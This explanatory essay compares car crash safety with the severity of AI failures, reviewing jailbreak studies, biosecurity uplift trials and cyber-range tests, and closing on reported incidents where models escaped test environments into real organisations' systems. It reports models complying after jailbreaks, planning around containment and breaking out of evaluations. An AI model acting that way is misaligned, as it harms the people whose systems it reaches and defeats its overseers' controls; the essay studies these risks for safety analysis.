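# Why the harm done by an AI failure grows with capability, when car crash injuries need not

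## How car safety separates avoiding a crash from surviving one

The harm a technology does depends on how often it fails and how bad each failure is. Car safety engineers have treated these as separate problems for more than half a century. Brakes, lights and stability control make crashes less frequent, while seat belts, airbags and rigid passenger compartments reduce injuries when a crash happens. Neither kind of protection depends much on how powerful the car is, and a car with a high top speed can protect its occupants in a given impact as well as a slow car, or better.

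Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also work hard to make failures rarer, but it is less clear that anyone can limit the harm of each failure as the systems grow more capable. One argument holds that AI differs from cars in this respect because a more capable AI model gives more help when it complies with a harmful request, does more damage with the same access to computers and data, and may plan around the barriers meant to contain it. This argument depends on a contrast with cars, so the first thing to check is whether the contrast describes cars accurately.

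### Before, during and after the crash

Crash avoidance covers the features of a car that make crashes less frequent. Crashworthiness is how well the car protects people in a given kind of crash. The US federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), separates the two in its standards, numbering those for crash avoidance from 100, those for crashworthiness from 200 and those against post-crash fire from 300. Standard 126 requires electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car begins to lose traction. Standard 208 covers seat belts and frontal airbags.

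Researchers measure crash avoidance by how often crashes happen, and crashworthiness by the injuries that result from a known kind of impact. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reported an insurance industry study of the first kind, in which cars with automatic emergency braking had 13 per cent lower rates of property damage claims.

The practice of sorting safety measures by when they act owes much to William Haddon Jr., an American highway safety researcher who around 1970 developed the grid that injury researchers now call the Haddon matrix. Its three rows are the periods before, during and after a crash. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies for terrorist subway bombings* lists its four columns as the person, the vehicle, the physical environment and the social environment. The simplified version below merges the last two columns and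 takes most of its first two rows from *A life course approach to injury prevention*.

| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Driving skill, speeding | Good brakes, visibility | Speed limits, graduated licensing |
| During | Seat belt use | Seat belts, airbags | Roadside objects that absorb impact |
| After | First-aid skills | Ease of access, fire risk | Rescue services |

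Each cell of the matrix is a place to intervene, and work on one cell need not wait for work on another. A road authority can lower a speed limit without any change to airbags. The matrix also applies outside car safety. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* matches the matrix's three rows to primary, secondary and tertiary prevention in medicine, and notes that Haddon used the matrix to describe an outbreak of polio.

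Euro NCAP, the European body that crash-tests new cars for consumers, rebuilt its ratings on this pattern in 2026. The new scheme draws on the Haddon matrix and has four stages: Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance, Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety (Euro NCAP, 2025). Safe Driving includes driver monitoring and speed assistance, and Crash Avoidance covers emergency braking and lane support. Crash Protection is crashworthiness in the traditional sense, tested with dummies and barriers. Post-Crash Safety covers rescue, with features such as door handles that still work after an impact or an automatic call that tells the emergency services how many people were in the car.

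Euro NCAP scores each stage out of 100. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) requires at least 80 per cent in every stage for five stars, 70 per cent for four and 60 per cent for three, with easier thresholds for Safe Driving in 2026 and 2027 and for Crash Avoidance in 2026 only. A car with full marks in three stages and 60 in Crash Protection gets three stars. The protocol lets up to five surplus points move between neighbouring stages among the first three, because neighbouring technologies sometimes address the same crashes, but five points would not lift this car to four stars. Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average, in which Crash Protection counts for half, but uses it only to rank the best cars of the year.

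The separation has exceptions even here. A car must earn at least 10 of the 20 points for softening an impact with a pedestrian or cyclist before it can earn any points for avoiding frontal collisions with them. The reason given in the protocol is that the two protections work better together.

### What each kind of protection has saved

In the United States, vehicle safety features that help people survive crashes have saved far more lives than those that prevent crashes. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, a study for NHTSA, Kahane (2015) estimated that these technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Grouping the study's itemised figures by standard number gives about 586,300 lives for crashworthiness, or 96 per cent, and about 27,200 for crash avoidance. Seat belts alone account for 329,715.

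These are estimates of deaths that did not happen. Kahane starts from actual deaths and works backwards, removing one technology at a time, newest first. If 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with airbags, about 510 would have died without airbags, because earlier evaluations found that airbags cut belted drivers' risk of death in such crashes by 25.3 per cent. Without seat belts as well, which cut the risk by 42 per cent, there would have been 879 deaths, and without the energy-absorbing steering column too, there would have been 1,000. The three technologies together would have saved 619 lives, but nobody can identify the people saved, and Kahane calls this step "a leap of faith".

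There are other reasons to be cautious about the 96 per cent figure. The order in which the study removes technologies changes how much credit each one gets, though not the total, and removing the newest first tends to favour old technologies. The study credits seat belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's official count of lives saved directly by belts was 12,174. The study also leaves out safer roads and campaigns against drunk driving, both of which prevent crashes. Stability control, the strongest of the avoidance technologies, was in only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road in 2012.

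Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars and LTVs*, estimated that 861,578 deaths were prevented from 1968 to 2019. When they measured the benefits in money, counting injuries and damage as well as deaths, crashworthiness accounted for 90 per cent of the total in 2000 and about 79 per cent in 2019. They attributed the fall to the spread of stability control.

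Consumer testing has pushed crashworthiness beyond the legal minimum. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has rated cars in crash tests since 1995. In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimate that those ratings saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. They compared death rates in cars rated "good" with those in lower-rated cars, then estimated how many more people would have died if the proportion of good-rated cars had stayed at its level when each test began. For belted occupants in side impacts, a good rating was associated with a 47 per cent lower death rate. Their total overlaps with NHTSA's, so the two can't be added together.

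### What a crash test holds fixed

Engineers can measure crashworthiness separately from performance because a crash test fixes nearly everything about the crash except the car's response to it. In the original IIHS frontal test, the car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, with 40 per cent of its width overlapping the barrier. The barrier's aluminium honeycomb face crushes in a known way. The dummy in the driver's seat is the size of an average man and has sensors in its head, neck, chest and legs. A propulsion system in the laboratory, rather than the car's engine, brings the car up to speed, so the car's top speed and acceleration do not count towards its score.

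Other tests follow the same principle. In the side test that IIHS introduced in 2003, a moving barrier shaped like a typical SUV or pickup strikes the car at 31 miles per hour. The roof test, which IIHS ran until 2022, measured whether a roof could bear four times the car's weight before it crushed by five inches.

Comparing cars in the same impact makes progress in protection easy to see. For its fiftieth anniversary, IIHS crashed a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air head-on into a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. The Bel Air's passenger compartment collapsed, while the Malibu's stayed intact. According to Schumacher and colleagues, the Malibu's driver would probably have walked away and the Bel Air's would have died.

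However, a rating is evidence only about impacts like the one in the test. IIHS investigators studied crashes in which people in good-rated cars still died or were seriously injured, and in 2012 the institute added a frontal test with only 25 per cent overlap. In 2017 it added a passenger-side version to make sure manufacturers improved both sides of the car.

### Where the independence ends

The energy that a crash has to dissipate grows with the square of speed. A moving car's kinetic energy is

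E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A car of 1,500 kilograms travelling at 40 miles per hour (17.9 metres per second) carries about 240 kilojoules. At 50 miles per hour it carries about 375 kilojoules. A quarter more speed has brought 56 per cent more energy, and the crushable structure at the front of the car can absorb only so much.

In *Impact of Speeds on Drivers and Vehicles*, Kim, Kelley-Baker and colleagues (2021) measured what happens past that point by crashing three 2010 Honda CR-Vs, a model with the top rating in the standard IIHS test. They used the same type of barrier and dummy each time and changed only the speed.

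| Impact speed | Energy relative to 40 mph | Risk of serious or worse injury | IIHS rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | – | 15% | Good |
| 50 mph | +56% | 59% | Poor |
| 55.9 mph | +95% | 78% | Poor |

Three cars of the same model were crash-tested at different speeds. At 40 miles per hour the passenger compartment barely deformed. At 50 the steering wheel moved up four inches, taking the airbag out of position, and the dummy's head went through the airbag and hit the wheel. At 55.9 the structure gave way, and parts of the interior moved 5 to 16 inches further in than at 40. Some protection remained, since the chest readings showed no sign of severe injury even at the highest speed. But these three tests are enough to show that a good rating at 40 miles per hour is little guide to how well a car protects people at 56.

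A car's performance can still affect injuries through how fast people drive. A powerful engine doesn't change a crash at 40 miles per hour, but it makes 60 easier to reach. Research on speed limits is relevant, though it concerns legal limits rather than engine power. Kim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which deaths on rural interstate highways rose after states raised their limits. In IIHS's *New crash tests show modest speed increases can have deadly consequences*, the institute's president argues that higher limits cancel out the benefits of airbags and better vehicle structures.

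A heavier car can shift harm from its own occupants to the people it hits. The IIHS frontal test simulates a collision between two vehicles of the same weight, but vehicles in real collisions often differ in weight. If a 2,000-kilogram car and a 1,000-kilogram car meet head-on at 40 miles per hour each and lock together, the wreck moves at about 13 miles per hour in the heavier car's direction. The heavier car's occupants change speed by about 27 miles per hour, and the lighter car's by about 53. Pedestrians have no vehicle structure to protect them. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) links a rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the growing number of SUVs. Euro NCAP's rating accounts for part of this harm by giving a fifth of its Crash Protection points to the protection of people outside the car.

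In a given impact, then, injuries need not be more severe when a car's performance is higher. On the road they may well be, because drivers use the extra performance, or because heavier cars hit lighter ones and pedestrians.

### Carrying the comparison over to AI

For an AI system, the counterpart of a crash is a failure, in which the system complies with a harmful request, takes a damaging action by mistake, or acts against its instructions. The failure rate is how often failures occur per task, request or period of use. Severity is the expected harm per failure. Capability is how well a model performs difficult tasks, regardless of how it tends to behave, so a model can be highly capable and rarely fail, or the reverse. Access is the tools, permissions, credentials and network connections that the people deploying a model give it.

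Multiplying the failure rate and severity by the number of times people use the system gives the harm to expect from it:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × severity

If a company gives an AI model a million tasks a year, one task in 10,000 fails, and each failure costs $2,000 on average, the company should expect 100 failures and a loss of $200,000 a year. Halving either the failure rate or the average cost of a failure would halve the loss, but doubling the number of tasks would undo either improvement.

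The rate of traffic deaths per mile equals crashes per mile multiplied by deaths per crash. According to Axios, the United States recorded 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, but one cannot tell from that rate alone which of the two factors has improved. Moderate gains in separate factors compound. In Kahane's figures, vehicle technology on its own cut car occupants' risk of death per mile to 44 per cent of its 1960 level by 2012, and everything else, including better roads and an older population of drivers, cut it to 43 per cent. Together they cut the risk to 19 per cent of its 1960 level.

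Severity in this formula is an average, so it can change just because the mix of crashes changes. If automatic braking prevents mostly gentle collisions, the average injury per crash rises even though no crash has become worse. Similarly, if a developer trains away a model's trivial errors, the remaining failures will be more serious on average. To learn whether capability itself makes failures worse, researchers have to compare similar failures at different levels of capability, as the crash laboratory compares similar crashes in different cars.

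The nearest equivalent of a fixed impact speed is fixed access. For example, two models, one more capable than the other, might each work as an agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision) on the same company's database. Both have the same password, permission to delete records and network connection, and both misread an instruction to tidy up old files. If the expected damage is the same, AI resembles cars. If the expected damage is greater with the more capable model, capability adds to severity, whereas engine power does not add to injury in a crash test. When the failure is compliance with a harmful request, the comparison should hold fixed the request, the person making it and that person's other resources.

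The comparison between crash tests and tests of AI failure is imperfect in two ways. First, a car cannot change its impact speed once the test is under way, whereas a model may gain more access than anyone meant to give it, for example by finding a stored password or an unpatched flaw. Second, a crash test can leave out the engine because the engine doesn't affect how the bodywork crumples. When an AI fails, it causes damage with the same abilities it uses for useful work, so a test that left them out would have nothing to measure.

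### The argument in premises

With access held fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. When a model complies with a harmful request, a more capable model gives more uplift, meaning that it improves a person's performance at the harmful task by more, compared with what other resources would allow.
2. When a model takes a damaging action, by mistake or against its instructions, a more capable model does more damage with the same access.
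3. Containment, meaning barriers outside the model that limit what its actions can reach, is less dependable against a more capable model, because such a model may plan around it.
4. Developers cannot cancel these effects with internal limits, meaning changes to the model itself that lower severity, without giving up much of the capability that makes the model useful.
5. Limits on severity may therefore have to lie outside the model. Such external limits range from restricted permissions to society's own defences.

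The first three premises are empirical. Researchers can test them by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't, by giving different models identical permissions, and by having models try to get past the barriers in question. None of the premises has to hold in every case for the argument to matter, and each may hold in one domain and fail in another. For example, if a model already gives complete instructions for a simple harmful task, a better model can add little. A more capable agent may also notice a mistake halfway through and stop, so that its greater capability reduces the damage.

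Premise 4 is partly conceptual. It assumes that useful and harmful abilities are largely the same, which is plausible for writing software but less so for detailed knowledge of particular pathogens. How far training can separate them is also an empirical question, and if it can separate them well, the conclusion is much weaker. The premises don't cover the failure rate, which could fall as models improve. The product of the three terms could then fall even while severity rises.

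Premise 3 is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because if capable models can get around external barriers, moving the limits outside the model looks like a poor remedy. The argument needs at least some external limits that do not depend on a barrier holding against the model. One candidate is withholding a password, as long as the model cannot get it another way. Another is fixing a software flaw before a person or machine tries to exploit it.

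## What a more capable model adds when it complies with a harmful request

Developers train AI models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and other serious harms. This makes harmful compliance rarer, much as crash avoidance makes crashes rarer. But a request sometimes gets through, either because the user has a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse) or because the model misjudges the user's purpose. The model then answers with the skill it has, so one that can explain cell biology well to a student can explain it equally well to someone who wants to hurt people.

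The harm an answer does depends on the user as well as the answer. A trained virologist gains nothing from a correct account of basic virology, and a fact on the first page of search results was already available to everyone. An answer adds to the harm only if it lets the user do something they would otherwise have failed to do, or do it faster or better.

### Uplift and its baseline

Measuring uplift requires a baseline, and researchers usually compare people who have a model with similar people who have only internet search. If p₁ is the chance of success with the model and p₀ the chance without it, there are two simple ways to express uplift:

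absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

relative uplift = p₁ ÷ p₀

Suppose a model raises the success rate at one task from 2 to 6 per cent, and at another from 30 to 60 per cent. The relative uplift is larger at the first task, three times against two. But for every 100 people who get help, the model produces 4 extra successes at the first task and 30 at the second. Severity follows the absolute figure. If each success does harm H, the harm to expect from helping one person is

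added harm = (p₁ − p₀) × H

A more capable model can increase this by raising p₁, or by making more ambitious projects possible, which raises H.

Once anyone can download a model that gives a certain kind of help, a newer model that gives the same help adds nothing, so the fair comparison for a new model is often an older one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a pilot study of this kind. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

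The task was harmless, and one pilot on one task provides only limited evidence. But the pilot's design is right for testing the first premise, because only the model changes while the task and working time stay the same.

### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak could limit the severity of harm if it confused the model and made its answers worse, a loss of ability that researchers call the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this tax changes as models improve. The researchers ran 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked working safeguards, on five standard multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. They tested five versions of Claude, which is made by their employer, Anthropic. The models ranged in capability from Haiku 4.5 to Opus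 4.6, which they also tested with extended thinking, a setting that has the model reason at length before answering.

For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of posing the questions and kept the best score, since a determined attacker would do the same. They then calculated

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its performance on average, and Opus 4.6 with extended thinking lost 7.7 per cent. These losses widen the gap between a weak model and a strong one. If two models scored 60 and 85 per cent without a jailbreak, the same losses would reduce their scores to about 40 and 78, widening the gap from 25 points to 38.

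The actual scores follow this pattern. The table averages the accuracy figures of Zhu and colleagues over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% |
| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% |

The gap grows from 22 points in the top row to 36 in the bottom row. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on every benchmark. Part of the explanation is that weaker models often get confused by the jailbreak itself and never properly get to the question.

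The pattern did not hold on a benchmark about planning how to assemble pieces of DNA, which takes several steps of reasoning. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking fell from 97 to 73 per cent and Haiku 4.5 from 58 to 40, so the stronger model lost more points and the gap narrowed slightly. Across all the models, losses were nearly twice as large on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning as on the one that needed the least.

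Serious misuse is likely to involve long projects more than single questions. Zhu and colleagues also tried nine jailbreaks on an agent built on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Its average loss in performance was 40 per cent on open-ended biology tasks, against 8 to 15 per cent for the same model on the multiple-choice questions. They call this result preliminary. The jailbreaks were built for single questions, and one designed for agents might reduce performance less. They tested only one model, so the result also doesn't show whether the loss on such tasks shrinks with capability.

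An average over 28 jailbreaks may be the wrong figure for judging the worst case, since an attacker needs only one that works. The strongest jailbreak in the set lowered the score of Opus 4.6 with extended thinking by about 2 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. Most of the others do not get past the filters that Anthropic now runs alongside its models. These filters affect how often harmful compliance happens, and capability may too. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) found that more capable models were more likely to carry out harmful actions when another agent manipulated them.

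The benchmark questions were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assumed that the losses would be similar on harmful ones. All the models came from a single family. Within those limits, the results give little reason to expect that a jailbreak would make a capable model's compliance less harmful, at least for questions it can answer in a single response.

### Scoring the harmful answers themselves

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HarmProfile*, studied what models write when they do comply. They collected more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models in 13 families, in 15 categories that include weapons, fraud, harassment and malicious software. Each model received a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, made up of two equal parts:

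harmfulness = 0.5 × grader's score + 0.5 × win rate

The grader, StrongREJECT, is an automated tool that rates how harmful an output is on a continuous scale. To calculate the win rate, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare ten of a model's outputs in each category with those of three other models and pick the more harmful one each time. They also scored how varied each model's outputs were in wording, meaning and topic.

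Ma and colleagues then compared both scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. More capable models produced a wider range of harmful output, with a correlation of 0.55. If the two were unrelated, a correlation that strong would arise less than 2 per cent of the time. For harmfulness the correlation was 0.35, which would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. They write in their abstract that both range and harmfulness grow with capability, but these figures only suggest this for harmfulness and don't establish it.

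Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences between developers. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 0.45 and 0.40 for harmfulness, while those with 27 billion or more scored between 0.61 and 0.66. The 27-billion version scored highest, above even a version with 122 billion. Harmfulness rose with size up to a point and then stayed roughly level, although the largest model had the widest range of output.

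A high score doesn't show that a response would cause harm in the world. The grader and the judge only read text, and nobody tests the instructions, so a confident, detailed answer can score well despite a mistake that would make it useless. The score also has no baseline, so a model that reproduced a public web page about explosives would get credit for harmful content even though it gave the user nothing beyond what a search engine would.

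The win rate is also limited because it only ranks models against each other. If every model became twice as dangerous, the average win rate would still be one half. The rank correlation between the two parts of the score was also only 0.41.

The result about range may be more useful for judging uplift, because a user with an unusual aim is more likely to get help from a model that can write about many kinds of harm than from one that repeats a few familiar scenarios. But to find out how valuable that help is, researchers have to watch people use it.

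### Novices at a computer

Early trials found that access to a model helped people only a little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI evaluation in which 100 participants answered questions about creating biological threats. Access to GPT-4 improved their accuracy at most mildly compared with internet access alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The review also cites an exercise by RAND, a US research organisation, in which teams planned biological attacks. Plans drawn up with a model's help were not significantly more viable than those drawn up without it.

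The results were different with models from 2025, at least for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Some participants could use only internet search, while others could also use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

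Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent with models, or roughly three and a half times. They report this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). On one test of practical virology, novices scored 5 per cent with the internet and 28 per cent with models, while expert virologists scored 22 per cent without models. The comparison with experts is rough because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

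Models gave no clear uplift on one of the eight sets. Novices without models scored 58 per cent and those with models 53 per cent, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for this task, so nobody needed help to find it. A model can have little to add when the baseline is good enough. Part of the instructions was missing and some models refused to help, which may also have affected the scores, but the explanation fits the definition of uplift.

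Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own trials, novices who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 showed notable uplift on tasks about acquiring biological weapons. They say the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Earlier uplift studies were often tiny, however, with as few as 8 to 10 participants.

### Novices in a laboratory

Knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help with the physical work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions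 in a laboratory, working alone on tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few successes make the result hard to interpret. The researchers had planned the trial expecting 19 per cent of participants to succeed without models and 40 per cent with them. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled results across all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift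 from the models of that period, but it is compatible with a moderate uplift or none.

The group with models did better on other measures. Its members finished growing cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger proportion of them reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Yet participants in both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to handle cells and equipment in a way that a written answer can't.

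Participants in the two trials used much the same generation of models, but Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Hong and colleagues found at most a modest one. The difference probably comes less from the models' capability than from the tasks. How much a given model adds depends on what other obstacles the user faces.

The models' mistakes were part of the problem in the laboratory too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing the right materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original count credited 56 of them with the right choice. But many had ordered several options at once, including the right ones. According to the notebooks, only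 33 used the correct materials in their last attempt. Twenty-nine of those also chose a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

On the original count, 56 people had the right materials and 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, so lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. On the new count, only 29 people had the right materials, and the same 12 successes make up 41 per cent. Models had often given wrong advice, especially in response to poor questions. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with current models might find that they help more.

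### When uplift levels off and when it jumps

Both trials fit a simple picture in which a harmful project succeeds only if every step does. With three steps, the chance of success is

p = chance of a sound plan × chance of getting the materials × chance of carrying out the work

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. The numbers in the next table are invented. They follow a novice and a skilled laboratory worker who lacks knowledge of one specialism, and they assume that the model helps only with the plan.

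| | Sound plan | Materials | Carrying it out | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, no model | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Novice, good model | 80% | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| Novice, perfect model | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Skilled worker, no model | 10% | 90% | 80% | 7.2% |
| Skilled worker, good model | 80% | 90% | 80% | 57.6% |

A perfect model helps a novice barely more than a good one does, because materials and hands-on work already limit the result. Extra capability would matter again only if it helped with one of these, for instance by helping the novice recognise from a photograph what had gone wrong with an experiment.

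For the skilled worker the same good model supplies the last missing step. The relative uplift is eight times for both people, but the absolute uplift is 3.5 percentage points for the novice and about 50 for the skilled worker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* raises a similar possibility, that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. A trial with novices could therefore find little uplift from a model that would make a large difference to someone better prepared. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who helped to run the laboratory trial, one recommendation is to start piloting studies of expert uplift now. (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial.)

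In the laboratory task, better advice could have raised the success rate sharply, but only up to a limit. Sixty people with models requested materials, and 41 per cent of those who then chose materials and method correctly went on to succeed. If better advice had led all 60 to the right choices, and they had done equally well at the bench, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The success rate would have doubled without any improvement in hands-on skill. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Once everyone was choosing correctly, better advice on materials could not raise the number further.

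Physical work holds back scientists too. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Someone planning harm also needs money and equipment. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so their trial did not test whether a model helps people obtain either. If a model doesn't help with this, absolute uplift would be smaller outside the trial than inside it, because some people with good advice would never get started.

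Someone who can do the laboratory work must still intend harm, avoid detection, and release what they have made.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) doubt that hands-on skill is such a strong barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that models can already guide motivated users through the development of biological weapons. The corrected count from the laboratory trial partly supports them, because bad advice caused failures that had looked like clumsiness. But even if a model gives good guidance, measuring how much it adds requires a comparison with what the same user could have managed without it. The best comparison so far found a modest effect, with models that are now well over a year old.

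The first premise is therefore better supported for tasks that a person can finish at a computer, with no cells to keep alive and few materials to buy. METR's pilot tested a task of this kind, and the better model nearly doubled the speed of work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were helping. On one molecular biology test, the novices with models averaged 25 per cent, while the best model on its own scored 49. The novices were not using all of the models' capability, a limit that would not apply to an agent that carried out the whole task itself.

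## What a more capable model damages with the same access

When a novice follows a model's advice, the novice's skill and patience limit what the advice leads to. An agent with a password and a network connection does the work itself, so those limits no longer apply. It can also cause harm that nobody intended, by misreading an instruction or by pursuing a legitimate task in a way that damages someone else's property.

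The argument's second premise is that a more capable model does more damage with the same access. Companies tend to give more capable models wider permissions, and any model can do more damage with wider permissions, so a fair test of the premise has to keep permissions equal.

### Why the same password is worth more to a more skilled agent

Permissions limit what an agent may do in a single step, but how far it gets over many steps depends on its skill. Suppose a company gives an agent a login to one server to repair a broken report. A weak agent finds a few files it can read and edit. A stronger one may also work out that the server sends data to the billing system every night, so a change made on the server takes effect in billing too. It can combine several such discoveries, keep working usefully for hours, and try another way when a step fails.

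Small differences in skill add up over a long chain of steps. If a piece of damage takes n steps, each with the same chance s of success, and one failure ends the attempt, then

chance of completing the chain = sⁿ

The next table uses invented figures for two models that have the same login and have gone wrong in the same way. Getting from the server to the company's customer database takes ten steps, and damage to the database would cost $100,000.

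| | Success per step | Reaches the database | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80% | 11% | $11,000 |
| Stronger model | 95% | 60% | $60,000 |
| Stronger model that recovers from half its failed steps | 97.5% | 78% | $78,000 |

Capability matters most when the access is narrow and the valuable things are many steps away. In this example, the stronger model is less than a fifth better at each step, but it does more than five times the damage, even if it never recovers from a failed step. If the database were one step away, the stronger model would do only about 1.2 times the damage. If the login already gave full control of the database, a weak model could wipe it as thoroughly as a strong one.

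The calculation assumes that both models continue towards the database. A stronger model might instead detect at the second step that it has strayed from its task, so arithmetic alone can't show whether the premise is true.

### Simulated networks with the same starting point

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs simulated computer networks for practising attacks, called cyber ranges. These are the closest equivalent to a crash test with a fixed impact speed. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the ranges measure how far a model can carry an attack after it has gained initial access to the network.

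One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's July 2026 comparison, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

In AISI's earlier tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the older Opus 4.6 completed 16. The early version took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. In May 2026 AISI reported that a later version had done so in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, a gap between six and three could easily arise by chance. However, the later version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, which it did in three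 of ten attempts.

The July comparison added two models from Chinese developers. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5.

An average number of steps may understate how much severity grows. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the milestones on AISI's chart run from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. A model that gets no further than reconnaissance has not damaged anything yet, but one with full control could copy or delete everything on the network.

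The same chart shows that stronger models gain more from extra working time. Older models such as GPT-4o stop making progress early, while the curves for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply after the first million tokens. Letting an agent run overnight therefore increases the damage it could do much more when the model is strong than when it is weak.

These tests are the best support for the second premise, because the network and the starting point stay the same while the model changes. But the models were told to attack, so their scores show how much damage a model can do with a given foothold. A model that enters someone's network by mistake may do far less. The simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones. Anthropic notes in its system card (safety report) for Mythos Preview that the simulated networks outside evaluators used lacked features such as defensive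 software.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which a Claude model had entered the systems of real organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth among runs that the first search had missed.

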